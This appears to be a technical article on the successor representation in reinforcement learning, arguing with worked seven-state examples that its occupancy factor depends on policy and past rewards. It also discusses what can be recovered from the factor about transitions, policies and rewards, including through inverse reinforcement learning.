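# Policy Dependence of the Successor Representation and the Separation of World Knowledge from Goals

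## The successor representation and the claim that it separates world from goals

The successor representation (SR) is a method from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward how to act. It estimates how good a situation is for an agent by splitting the estimate into two factors: a forecast of which situations the agent will pass through later, and a list of what each of them is worth. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Neuroscientists now treat it as a hypothesis about how brains plan, and AI researchers use it to build agents meant to take up new tasks without further training. People in both fields often describe the forecast as knowledge of the world and the list as a statement of goals. This is only partly right, because the forecast concerns the agent's own movements, which depend on the goals it was pursuing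 when it learned.

### States, policies and values

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s (such as positions in a maze), a set of actions a, and a transition model P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s'. "World knowledge" here means only knowledge of P. The agent receives a numerical reward R(s) in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

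The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

V^π(s) = E_π[ R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + γ²R(s_2) + … | s_0 = s ]

The superscript π matters. A crossroads is worth a lot to an agent that will turn towards the food and little to one that will turn away. Actions have values too: Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards. An agent that knows Q^π can pick the action with the highest Q^π in every state, and the policy it gets that way is at least as good as π. The best possible policy, π*, has values V* that satisfy the Bellman equation:

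V*(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V*(s')

A model-based agent learns P and R and computes values from them when it chooses an action. It adapts well to change but needs a lot of computation, because the best action now depends on the best actions at later steps. A model-free agent stores the values themselves. It chooses quickly, but when a reward moves, its stored values for states throughout the environment go out of date. The SR falls between the two. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, describe it as a precompiled version of the model under a given policy.

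### From one-step transitions to long-run visits

Fix a policy π. Averaging the transition model over that policy's choices gives a matrix of one-step moves between states:

T^π(s,s') = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

Each entry of T^π already depends on both the world and the agent's behaviour. If T^π(s,s') is zero, either no action leads from s to s', or the agent never takes the actions that do.

Now write the rewards of all states as a vector r. The agent collects r at once, T^π r on average one step later, (T^π)² r a step after that. So

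V^π = r + γT^π r + γ²(T^π)² r + … = (I + γT^π + γ²(T^π)² + …) r

where I is the identity matrix. *Reward Bases* gives the same derivation and calls the last step a simple rebracketing, which it is. The sum in the brackets is the SR. It is a geometric series, and just as 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) for a number x between 0 and 1, the matrix series has a closed form when γ is below 1:

M^π = (I − γT^π)^(−1), and therefore V^π = M^π r

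The entry M^π(s,s') is the expected discounted number of visits to s' by an agent that starts in s and follows π, counting the start as a visit. Each row contains the entries for one starting state, and in a task that never ends it adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The policy determines how this fixed total is divided among states, so more time in one part of the environment means less in another.

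Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) describe a trade-off between memory and computation in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. The agent has to store a number for every pair of states, but it can then find the value of a state by multiplying that state's row of M^π by the vector of rewards, without simulating future steps.

An agent can learn M^π without first learning P. The matrix satisfies a recursion much like the one for values: the visits forecast from s are one visit to s itself plus the discounted forecast from wherever the agent goes next. After each step from s to s', the agent moves its stored row for s a little towards that target:

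M(s,:) ← M(s,:) + α [ 1_s + γM(s',:) − M(s,:) ]

Here M(s,:) is the row of M for s, 1_s is a row of zeros with a single 1 at s, and α is a learning rate. This is temporal-difference learning, the standard method for learning values from experience, with visits in place of rewards. As Vértes and Sahani point out, the term in square brackets measures errors in predicting states, whereas the usual version measures errors in predicting reward. Rewards can still influence M, even though they do not appear in the rule, because they can affect the agent's choices, which lead to the next state s'.

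### A seven-state example

A small decision tree illustrates the matrix. From state 1 the agent can go to state 2 or state 3. State 2 leads to 4 or 5, and state 3 leads to 6 or 7. Moves are deterministic, the episode ends at states 4 to 7, only those states carry reward, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes a similar task, with three end states instead of four, in which a large new reward appeared at an end state that human subjects had learned not to choose.

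The agent trains on one set of rewards. Two later changes alter the rewards at the end states without changing any of the paths.

| Rewards | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 | State 7 | Best route from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 1 → 3 → 6 |
| After the first change | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 1 → 2 → 4 |
| After the second change | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 → 2 → 4 |

In training the best choices are 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and, since 20 beats 10, 1 to 3. Call this the training policy. Its one-step matrix T^π has a 1 for each of those three moves and zeros everywhere else. Two steps take the agent from 1 to 6, three steps take it nowhere because the episode is over, and so the series stops by itself at M^π = I + T^π + (T^π)², even without discounting. The first three rows are:

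| Starting from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rows 4 to 7 each hold a single 1, for the end state itself. Multiplying the first three rows by the training rewards gives the correct values of 20, 10 and 20.

### Successor features

One count per state is fine for seven states and hopeless for a robot arm. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea by describing each transition with a short vector of features φ(s,a,s'), and by writing the expected reward as a weighted sum of them:

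r(s,a,s') = φ(s,a,s')·w

In one of their test environments, for instance, the agent picks up objects of several classes, and the reward weights w say how good or bad each class is. The successor features ψ^π are then the expected discounted sum of future features under π, and the same regrouping as before gives

ψ^π(s,a) = E_π[ φ_1 + γφ_2 + γ²φ_3 + … | s, a ], and Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w

where φ_1 describes the first transition, φ_2 the second, and so on. Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which φ stands where the reward would be, so in principle any method that learns action values can learn ψ^π as well. The weights are easier still. Fitting w to observed rewards is ordinary regression.

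In principle, the linear form does not restrict which rewards can be represented, as Barreto and colleagues note, because one of the features could be the reward itself. The SR is the special case with one feature for every possible transition. Far fewer are usually enough, since there is no need for more features than there are transitions that ever carry reward. In the decision tree, four features are enough, one for arrival at each end state. The training weights are w = (0, 10, 20, 0). Under the training policy, going from state 1 to state 2 has successor features (0, 1, 0, 0) and going from state 1 to state 3 has (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives action values of 10 and 20.

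The successor measure is a version of the successor representation for continuous spaces that needs no features. It adds up the discounted probabilities that the agent will be in a given region, instead of counting visits to single states. All of these representations pair an occupancy factor (M^π or ψ^π), which predicts visits or features, with a reward part that specifies how rewarding they are.

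### The separation claim

The strongest form of the claim is that the occupancy factor describes how the world works and the reward part, w, describes what the agent wants. On this view, the agent needs only a new w when its goal changes, and it can keep w when the world changes.

The abstract of Dayan's paper makes a more modest claim, that an agent should represent two states as similar when similar states follow them. Later authors trace the modular reading back to the same paper. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) credits it and a later paper by Gershman with the point that an agent can relearn one factor while the other stays intact. Barreto and colleagues say that successor features decouple the environment's dynamics from its rewards, so that only the affected module needs relearning. They give the examples of an animal that wants water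 at one hour and food at another, and a manufacturer with a stable production line and volatile prices. In both cases the dynamics stay the same and only the reward weights change.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) state the claim most directly in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, writing that SRs "disentangle the dynamics of the MDP [Markov decision process] and the reward function". They study zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent first explores without any rewards, then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy with no further learning or planning. The idea is still in use. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the linear split of dynamics from reward as the theoretical basis for evaluating a policy under varying rewards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on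 agents that adapt to a new reward with a single linear regression.

The claim is correct as algebra. V^π = M^π r holds exactly for every reward vector r, so an agent that keeps its policy and gets new rewards can compute its new values immediately. Authors differ in how carefully they state the condition that the policy stays fixed. Vértes and Sahani say that for a fixed policy only the reward function needs relearning. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that the SR captures the dynamics of the decision process "independent of the reward", although it also mentions that the visits are for a given policy.

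Barreto and colleagues define successor features as a summary of the dynamics that π induces in the environment. They contrast them with predictive state representations, an older scheme meant to summarise the whole environment rather than the course of a single policy. The dynamics separated from the rewards are therefore those of T^π, which differ from world knowledge in the sense of P. Although the formula for M^π has no reward term, M^π can still depend on earlier rewards through the policy they selected. How much of P an observer could recover from M^π is a separate question.

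### The best policy changes with the reward

An agent with a new goal usually needs to know what to do, not only how well its old behaviour would serve that goal. Piray and Daw point out that M^π r gives the value of continuing to follow π, which in general differs from the value of choosing well, and that a change of goals implies a new best policy with its own SR. Others make much the same point in passing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, lists dependence on a given policy as one of the SR's two key limitations (the other is that it assumes a finite set of states). *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) praises the SR's flexibility but adds that the optimal policy also changes with the reward, in a way that is not straightforward to determine from the SR alone.

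Rearranging the algebra cannot remove this problem. In the derivation of M^π, r could be factored out of the series because T^π is the same matrix whatever the rewards are. But the equation for V* has a maximum over actions at every step, and the maximizing action depends on r. One can still write V* = M^(π*) r, but π* is a function of r, so the supposedly reward-free factor changes with the reward. Russek and colleagues likewise observe that to build the matrix for the optimal policy, an agent would need access to rewards while constructing its forecast of states, which the design was meant to avoid.

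The agent can instead compute values from the current matrix and the new rewards, improve its policy, obtain the occupancy matrix for the improved policy, and repeat until nothing changes. This is policy iteration, and Piray and Daw say it is the only way to reach the optimal values through the SR equation. The need for a new matrix each round matters less when the new best policy is close to the old one, because the old SR then still gives useful values. The zero-shot methods of Touati and colleagues learn successor features or measures for a family of policies, each tied to a task, and use regression on a new reward to select a policy from the family.

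In the seven-state tree, both reward changes move the best route from 1 → 3 → 6 to 1 → 2 → 4. The transition model is unchanged, and the training matrix still correctly describes the training policy. But the first row of the matrix for the new best policy has ones at states 1, 2 and 4, while the first row of the training matrix has them at 1, 3 and 6.

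## What an occupancy matrix reveals about the environment, the policy and the rewards

Suppose an observer has only an agent's exact matrix M^π and wants to know where the agent can go, how it chooses actions and what its goals are. A real agent learns its matrix from incomplete data and gets some entries wrong, but this learned matrix can't settle any question that the exact one leaves open.

### Getting the single steps back

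M^π adds up the agent's whole future, so the individual steps might seem to have disappeared into the totals. In fact they are easy to get back. M^π is the inverse of I − γT^π, so inverting it again and rearranging gives

T^π = (I − (M^π)^(−1)) / γ

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) uses the same inversion to connect SRs with one-step models. In the seven-state tree, the inversion amounts to a subtraction. The first row of the training matrix has ones at states 1, 3 and 6, and the third row has ones at 3 and 6. Subtracting the third row from the first leaves only the visit to state 1 itself, so the agent's first move from state 1 must be to state 3. The observer does not need to know γ beforehand, because each row of I − (M^π)^(−1) sums to γ wherever the episode continues.

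The formula depends on how one counts visits. *Reinforcement Learning* starts counting at the next step, leaving out the visit to the starting state, so its matrix is M = T^π(I − γT^π)^(−1). In the tree this matrix has no inverse, but the one-step matrix can still be recovered as M(I + γM)^(−1). *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) multiplies the matrix by 1 − γ so that each row is a probability distribution, and an observer has to divide that factor out first.

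An observer can recover T^π from the occupancy matrix, but not P. Each row of T^π averages the transition model over the agent's choices, so different combinations of model and policy can produce the same row. For example, a row with probability one half at each of two next states fits an agent that chooses with equal probability between two deterministic actions, one leading to each state. It fits equally well an agent that always takes the same action, when that action leads to either state with equal probability. With |A| actions per state, P contains |A| times as many numbers as T^π, and the policy is also unknown. The matrices of all possible policies together would determine which moves are available in each state, but the observer has only one of them.

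If the entry in T^π for s and s' is positive, some action leads from s to s', but such an action may also exist when the entry is zero.

### The locked door

A zero in the SR can mean either that the agent cannot get from one state to another or that its policy never takes it there. In the tree, suppose a locked door removes the move from state 2 to state 4. The training policy goes from 2 to 5, so locking the door changes neither T^π nor any of the 49 entries of the training SR. The training policy is also still the best one, because state 4 was worth nothing in training. An agent trained with the door locked therefore ends up with the same matrix as an agent trained with it open.

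The difference starts to matter at the first reward change, when state 4 becomes worth 40. The best route from state 1 now earns 40 if the door is open, but still earns 20, at state 6, if it is locked. M^π and r are the same in both worlds, so any rule that uses only these makes the same choice at state 1 in both, and that choice is wrong in one of them. The usual calculation values state 2 at 10 and state 3 at 20, so the agent goes to state 3. That is correct if the door is locked, but earns 20 less than the best route if it is open.

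Adding a secret passage from state 1 directly to state 4 would also leave the training matrix unchanged, as would any other addition or removal that doesn't affect the three moves the agent makes.

A little exploration helps the observer tell an open door from a locked one. If the agent at state 2 tries state 4 one time in a hundred, an exact matrix has 0.01 in that position when the door is open and 0 when it is locked. But the entry is the probability that the agent tries the door multiplied by the probability that the door opens. The observer therefore cannot tell an open door that the agent rarely uses from a faulty one that it tries every time, if the faulty one opens once in a hundred attempts and otherwise sends the agent on to state 5.

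### Recording actions as well as states

Keeping track of actions removes this ambiguity. Russek and colleagues describe a state-action version of the SR, a matrix H with a row and a column for every pair of a state and an action. The entry H(sa, s'a') is the expected discounted number of times the agent will take action a' in state s', if it starts by taking a in s and follows π from then on. The one-step matrix underneath it is

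T_H(sa, s'a') = P(s'|s,a) π(a'|s')

and H relates to T_H just as M^π relates to T^π. The same inversion therefore works: T_H = (I − H^(−1))/γ.

Two steps separate the transition model from the policy in T_H. For fixed s, a and s', summing the entries of T_H over all a' gives P(s'|s,a), because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Dividing each entry by that sum, wherever it is above zero, gives π(a'|s'). An exact and complete H therefore contains the whole transition model and the policy at every state that some move leads to. The policy at any other state, such as state 1 in the tree, never enters H, because the first action in each row is given.

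The given first action is also the reason P comes out clean. It does not come from the policy, so the row for "take a in s" describes what a does even if the agent would never choose it. Lehnert and Littman reach the same result while recording only the first action. They use one matrix Ψ_a per action, which counts future visits to states when the agent starts with a and then follows π, and they recover the transitions for that action as

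P_a = (Ψ_a − I)(M^π)^(−1) / γ

They describe this as a one-to-one correspondence between transition matrices and action-conditional SRs.

In the tree, H has a row for the move from 2 to 4 even if the agent never makes that move. The row shows an arrival at state 4 if the door is open. If the door is locked, it shows where the attempt leads instead, perhaps back to state 2 and from there to 5. The claim that an occupancy factor contains knowledge of the world is therefore true of a complete H but false of M^π. H needs more memory than P because it has |A| times as many entries, so an agent that needs only the transition model would do better to store P.

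### Present is not the same as usable

One might expect an agent with H to handle the first reward change correctly, since H contains everything needed to find the new best route. It does not, if it computes values the usual way, by multiplying H by the rewards. With 40 at state 4, 10 at state 5 and 20 at state 6, the relevant moves come out as follows:

| Move | Value from H under the training policy | Value if the agent chooses well afterwards |
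|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 → 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 → 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 → 5 | 10 | 10 |

The row for 2 → 4 is right because the episode ends at state 4, so no later choice can affect it. The row for 1 → 2 is wrong because it assumes the agent follows the training policy after its first action. That policy goes from state 2 to state 5, so the predicted reward is still 10. At state 1, the agent compares 10 with 20 and goes to state 3. If the same agent started at state 2, it would go directly to state 4 and receive the reward of 40.

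To do better, the agent has to do more than multiply. It could extract P from H and plan with the Bellman equation, or it could use policy iteration, which needs only one round here. In that round, the agent switches to 4 at state 2 and computes a new H, in which 1 → 2 is worth 40.

An algorithm that Russek and colleagues call SR-MB shows this more clearly, because it stores P explicitly instead of inside a matrix inverse. It learns P and the agent's past policy separately, and combines them into T^π only when it has to choose. This works well when the world changes. If a barrier blocks a familiar path, the agent updates P next to the barrier, recomputes its SR and finds the detour. But when a larger reward appeared in a maze corner that the simulated agent had learned to walk away from, it kept heading for the smaller one. Although it knew P and had visited the new reward and learned its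 size, it still combined P with the old policy. The design doesn't let rewards influence the agent's predictions of future states, a restriction that Russek and colleagues based on the anatomy of the brain's decision circuits.

So "the agent knows that 2 leads to 4" can mean that someone could extract the fact from what the agent stores, or that the agent uses the fact when choosing. A wrong turn at state 1 is evidence only about whether the agent uses it. After the reward change, an agent with M^π and an agent with H both go to state 3. The agent with M^π has no record of the move from 2 to 4, while the agent with H has a correct record but doesn't use it in the calculation at state 1.

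### How exact and how complete the matrix has to be

Recovering P from H requires the agent to have tried every action in every state it can reach. If it never tried the door, the row for 2 → 4 still holds its initial values, and inverting H turns them into made-up transitions.

Small errors elsewhere do limited damage. Suppose the agent's estimate of M^π is off by a matrix E, and measure the size of a matrix by its largest row sum, ignoring signs. Call the size of E by this measure e. To first order, an error E in a matrix changes its inverse by −(M^π)^(−1) E (M^π)^(−1). Since (M^π)^(−1) = I − γT^π, its size is at most 1 + γ, and the resulting error in T^π is therefore at most

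(1 + γ)² e / γ

With γ = 0.9 this bound is about 4e, and it is at least 4e for every γ up to 1. The same bound holds for H and T_H, and for the P obtained from T_H by summing. The recovered policy is more sensitive to error, because computing it requires dividing by P(s'|s,a), which magnifies the error when that probability is small.

The factor of four matters because the entries of M^π are long-run totals, while those of T^π are probabilities. When γ is 0.9 and the task never ends, each row of M^π totals 10. Errors of 1% of that total come to 0.1 and can cause errors of about 0.4 in a row of T^π, which adds up to 1. When γ is 0.99, errors of 1% come to 1 and the bound is about 4. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the bound is no longer informative. For the door that the agent tries one time in a hundred, the bound guarantees that an observer can tell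 it from a locked one only if the errors in each row of M^π total less than about 0.0025.

Compressing the states into features loses information even without any error. With d features, the recursion for successor features gives d linear equations for each row of T^π, which has one unknown per state. Unless d is close to the number of states, many different rows satisfy these equations. The tree's four arrival features record where the agent ends up, and they would not change if a long corridor led from state 2 to state 5.

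Merging states can preserve the information needed to predict rewards. Lehnert and Littman give the example of a three-by-three grid in which entering the right-hand column earns a reward. Merging each column into one state produces a three-state world that yields the same rewards for any sequence of actions. They prove that merging preserves reward predictions when the merged states have the same expected rewards and the same transitions between groups. They also bound the error in predicting the next features by the error in the successor features, much like the bound above. If the merged states differ, even a one-step model, which is supposed to be independent of the policy, depends on where the agent has spent its time. Suppose a corridor leads from a first state to a second and on to a third, and the agent merges the first two. If it always starts in the first state, it leaves the merged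 state on half of its steps from there, but if it always starts in the second, it leaves on every step.

Forward-backward representations approximate the successor measures of many policies with products of short vectors. Zheng and colleagues show that an exact version needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. With fewer entries, the error in the optimal action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

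### Inferring rewards from occupancy

If the observer is willing to assume that the agent chose well, its occupancies also say something about what it wanted. Working back from behaviour to rewards is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and the SR appears naturally in the answer. A policy is optimal if no switch to another action in any state would improve on it. Values are M^π r, so for rewards attached to states the condition reads, for every action a,

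(T^π − P_a) M^π r ≥ 0

where P_a contains the transitions for action a and the inequality applies to each state separately.

Let r_4 to r_7 be the rewards at the four end states of the tree. The choice of 5 over 4 implies r_5 ≥ r_4, the choice of 6 over 7 implies r_6 ≥ r_7, and the choice at state 1 implies r_6 ≥ r_5. State 6 therefore has the highest reward or ties for it. If no two rewards are equal, only 3 of the 24 possible rankings of the end states satisfy these inequalities. The inequalities do not determine the sizes of the gaps between rewards. The true training rewards of 0, 10, 20 and 0 satisfy them, but so do 19, 19.5, 20 and 20, as well as four zeros.

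The condition contains P_a, which the observer cannot get from M^π, so the observer cannot tell which alternatives the agent turned down. If the door to state 4 is locked, the inequality r_5 ≥ r_4 drops out, 8 rankings remain possible instead of 3, and state 4 may be the agent's favorite. Uncertainty about the world therefore creates uncertainty about the goal. Having H as well would solve this, since it lists the alternatives.

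The inequalities also describe the rewards that shaped the policy, and those rewards may be out of date. After the first change, the reward in state 4 is 40, but the agent's matrix has not changed. An observer would still conclude from it that the agent values state 5 at least as much as state 4.

An agent that sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more about its values than one that always takes the best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers infer rewards from behaviour. Both fields often assume that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, a "softmax" rule. Under this rule, how often the agent takes each of two actions shows how far apart their values are, whereas a strictly optimal agent would show only which is larger. This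 still does not determine the rewards. With seven states and two actions in each, Rawat and Rust count 7 free numbers in the policy, but 106 in the rewards, the agent's beliefs about transitions and its discount factor combined. They also point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of π(a|s) explains any such behaviour perfectly, because it assumes that the agent prefers whichever actions it takes more often.

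Even if the observer knows P and γ, a large family of rewards remains. Choose any number h(s) for each state and replace the reward by

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s)

The agent gains h when it arrives in a state and loses it when it leaves. Every action value in state s falls by the same h(s), so the ranking of actions, the policy and its SR stay the same. This change to the rewards is called potential-based shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with the proof that for softmax agents it is essentially the only ambiguity left in the rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards of events with probability zero under the optimal policy are also ambiguous, such as reaching state 4 behind its locked door. For agents that always take the best action the ambiguity is wider, as the inequalities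 for the tree show. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the rewards compatible with a policy under a given assumption about how the agent chooses actions.

The choice within the family matters because its members all predict the same behaviour only while the world stays as it is. In the tree with its training rewards, suppose h is 15 at state 2 and zero everywhere else. The move from 1 to 2 now earns an extra 15, and both moves out of state 2 earn 15 less. The route through 2 to 5 is still worth 10 in total, so the agent still prefers the 20 at state 6. If the world then changes so that the action that used to lead from 1 to 2 leads directly to 5, that action is worth 10 under the true rewards, and the agent should stay with state 6. Under the shaped rewards it is worth 25, more than the 20 at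 state 6, because the agent gets the extra 15 but skips the move out of state 2 that would have subtracted it. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

The same fact suggests that an observer can address the problem by watching the agent in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the finding that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, and resolve the problem for softmax-type agents. According to Rawat and Rust's account of the result, two environments with sufficiently different transitions are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. An observer who already knows the reward can sometimes infer the agent's beliefs about the environment instead. Rawat and Rust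 describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward is obvious (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it). Given that reward and some assumptions about the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers believed serve direction affects their chances.

### Predicting occupancies to characterise an agent

Some researchers train a neural network to characterise agents from their observed behaviour instead of using algebra. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example called ToMnet. The network takes an agent's past episodes as input, compresses them into a short vector, and predicts the agent's next action in a new maze, the object the agent will eventually consume, and the agent's SR. In one experiment the mazes were 11 by 11 grids with random walls and four objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects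 and planned optimally.

ToMnet can make these predictions without inferring rewards. But when Rabinowitz and colleagues restricted the vector to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents, the agents' favourite objects were clearly visible in the plot. The same happened when the network predicted only the next action, so the SR target was not essential. The variety of mazes probably helped, because an agent that goes to the pink object from many places, past many walls, gives much better evidence of a preference than one that repeats a single route.

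In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues penalized a fifth of the agents so heavily for moving that they generally went to the closest object. If an agent had made a long trip to a distant object, ToMnet predicted with high confidence that it would seek out that object again. If the agent had gone to the closest object, the prediction was rightly less confident, because either the movement penalty or a preference for that object could explain a single such path.

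Another experiment studied agents with false beliefs. These agents saw only a small window around themselves, and the objects occasionally swapped places. When a swap happened out of sight, the agent's next move was the same as it would have been without the swap, and it corrected its course only later. Its measured SR therefore included visits on the way to where its favourite object used to be. Someone who looked only at the occupancies could easily mistake those visits for an interest in whatever stood there now.

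*Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) keeps the SR as one of its targets, alongside the agent's goal and next action, and adds a memory from which the network retrieves relevant past events. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate beliefs from desires outright. It simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 places, such as food outlets and classrooms. Unlike the locked door in the earlier example, all the places are open, but some pedestrians wrongly believe that certain ones are closed. The network works from paths and does not compute an SR. Its main clue is a change in habits. Someone who used to visit a place and has recently stopped may think it is closed.

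Doering and colleagues call the inference ill-posed and do not claim that behaviour alone can settle it. They trained the network on the simulator's record of what each pedestrian wanted and believed, but it still recovered desires much better than false beliefs. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and would be 100% for a perfect detector, was 33.3% for places that pedestrians wrongly thought were closed. A version of the network with no belief component predicted destinations with accuracy within one percentage point of the full network's. Predicting where these pedestrians would go therefore hardly required knowing whether they avoided a place because they disliked it or because they thought it was closed.

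## How rewards shape the occupancy factor during learning

An observer can infer rewards from an occupancy matrix only because the rewards affected the matrix while the agent was learning it. Rewards can affect the matrix in at least five ways, and fixing one may not fix the others. For instance, more data will correct a forecast for a place the agent has hardly visited, but it won't change a forecast that averages over an old policy.

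### Choices tuned to reward

The temporal-difference rule for M averages over the moves the agent makes, so rewards affect M once they have shaped the agent's choices. Madarasz (2019), in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, writes that for this reason the SR "implicitly encodes previous reward functions".

Suppose the agent in the seven-state tree takes the better action 95% of the time and the other 5%. After training, M(2,5) is 0.95 and M(2,4) is 0.05. Swapping the training rewards at states 4 and 5 would have swapped these two entries, even though every path in the tree stayed the same. Only the order of the rewards matters here, so raising the reward at state 5 from 10 to 15 would not change the matrix.

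One way to detect the effect is to train an agent on two reward functions in the same environment and compare the resulting SR matrices. Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, did this in a grid of four rooms, where the shortest route took 10 steps to the first goal and 18 to the second. They measured the change as the sum of squared differences between the two matrices, divided by the sum of squares of the first. The SR changed drastically, and significantly more than a variant that predicts over multi-step routines, such as going through a doorway. After training on the first goal, the two kinds of matrix were equally good as features for reproducing that goal's optimal values, but the ordinary SR was worse for the goal not yet used in training.

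Reaching the goal also ended the episode in this task, so some of the change may come from where episodes stopped. To isolate the effect of choices, an experimenter could have both agents relearn their matrices under the same fixed policy and the same rules for ending episodes. Any difference caused by their choices should then disappear.

### Greedy updates

An agent can also learn about one policy while following another, which is known as off-policy learning. It might act at random and still forecast what would happen if it always chose the best action from the next step on. The usual rule is

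a* = argmax_a' ψ(s',a')·w

ψ(s,a) ← ψ(s,a) + α [ φ(s,a,s') + γψ(s',a*) − ψ(s,a) ]

This is Q-learning, the standard off-policy method for learning action values, with features in place of rewards. Madarasz uses it for the SR, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) describes a similar procedure for neural networks. Russek and colleagues apply it to replayed memories in the SR-Dyna algorithm. Because the rule uses w to find a*, the learning target depends directly on the reward weights, even when the agent's behaviour is unrelated to reward.

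Suppose the agent tries every move in the tree many times at random. With the training weights (0, 10, 20, 0), a* at state 2 is the move to 5, so the successor features of going from 1 to 2 converge to (0, 1, 0, 0). If the first weight is 40 instead of 0, they converge to (1, 0, 0, 0) from the same experience.

To test this, one can train two copies of the learner on the same transitions, in the same order, but with different weights w. Both copies end up with the same ψ if they use the next action recorded in the data, but may not if they use the greedy action. Before the agent has found any reward, w may be all zeros, in which case all actions tie and the greedy learner's tie-breaking rule determines what ψ forecasts.

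Greedy updates let the forecast adapt to the current goal before the agent's behaviour does. But the forecast is then specific to that goal, and the agent has to relearn it when the goal changes.

### Places the agent rarely visits

Madarasz points out that an SR poorly represents states that are not on the way to earlier goals. The agent may then keep returning to old reward locations or take a poor route to a new one. Off-policy learning does not solve this, because the agent can update its forecast for a move only when it has data on that move.

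The agent that takes the better action 95% of the time reaches state 2 in 5% of episodes and goes on to state 4 in 5% of those, or once in 400 episodes. After 1,000 episodes, it has moved from state 2 to state 4 an average of 2.5 times. With a learning rate of 0.1, a forecast that started at 0 and should be 1 has reached 0.19 after two such moves and 0.27 after three. The agent has moved from state 2 to state 5 nearly 50 times, so the forecast for that move is about 0.99.

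Now state 4 becomes worth 40, as in the first reward change. An agent that has visited state 4 twice values the move to 4 at 7.6 and the move to 5 at about 9.9, so it chooses wrongly even when it starts at state 2. With three visits, it values the move to 4 at 10.8 and chooses correctly. The policy does not affect this forecast, because the episode ends on arrival and leaves no later choices to average over, so the old rewards matter only because they kept the agent away from state 4.

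An experimenter can recognise such errors by comparing them with visit counts. The errors should also shrink if the agent starts more episodes in the neglected states.

A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from the states and actions it has seen. Under the greedy rule, a* may be an action that never occurs in the data, in which case the learning target depends on an extrapolation that may be wrong. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of these extrapolation errors for agents that learn from a fixed dataset collected by an unknown policy.

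Rewards from earlier tasks can also influence how an agent explores a new one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which an agent began a new task by exploring with policies learned on earlier tasks, instead of exploring randomly as usual. The comparison isolates what better exploration contributes to transfer. It does not show that the agent can acquire knowledge independently of reward, because earlier rewards had shaped the policies used for exploration.

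### Episodes that end at the goal

In many experiments, the episode ends when the agent collects the reward. Russek and colleagues move their simulated agent from the rewarded state to a terminal state and set the terminal state's row in M to zero. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) drops the forecast of later features from the learning target whenever the next state is terminal. Both choices are correct for the task the agent faces, but they make the matrix depend on the goal's position.

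Suppose an agent always steps right in a corridor of five cells, with γ = 0.9, and the episode ends at the goal. If the goal is in cell 3, the row for cell 1 is (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0, 0). If the goal is in cell 5, the row is (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66), even though the corridor and the policy are the same. When the reward moves from cell 3 to cell 5, the old matrix gives cell 1 a value of zero because it includes no visits beyond cell 3.

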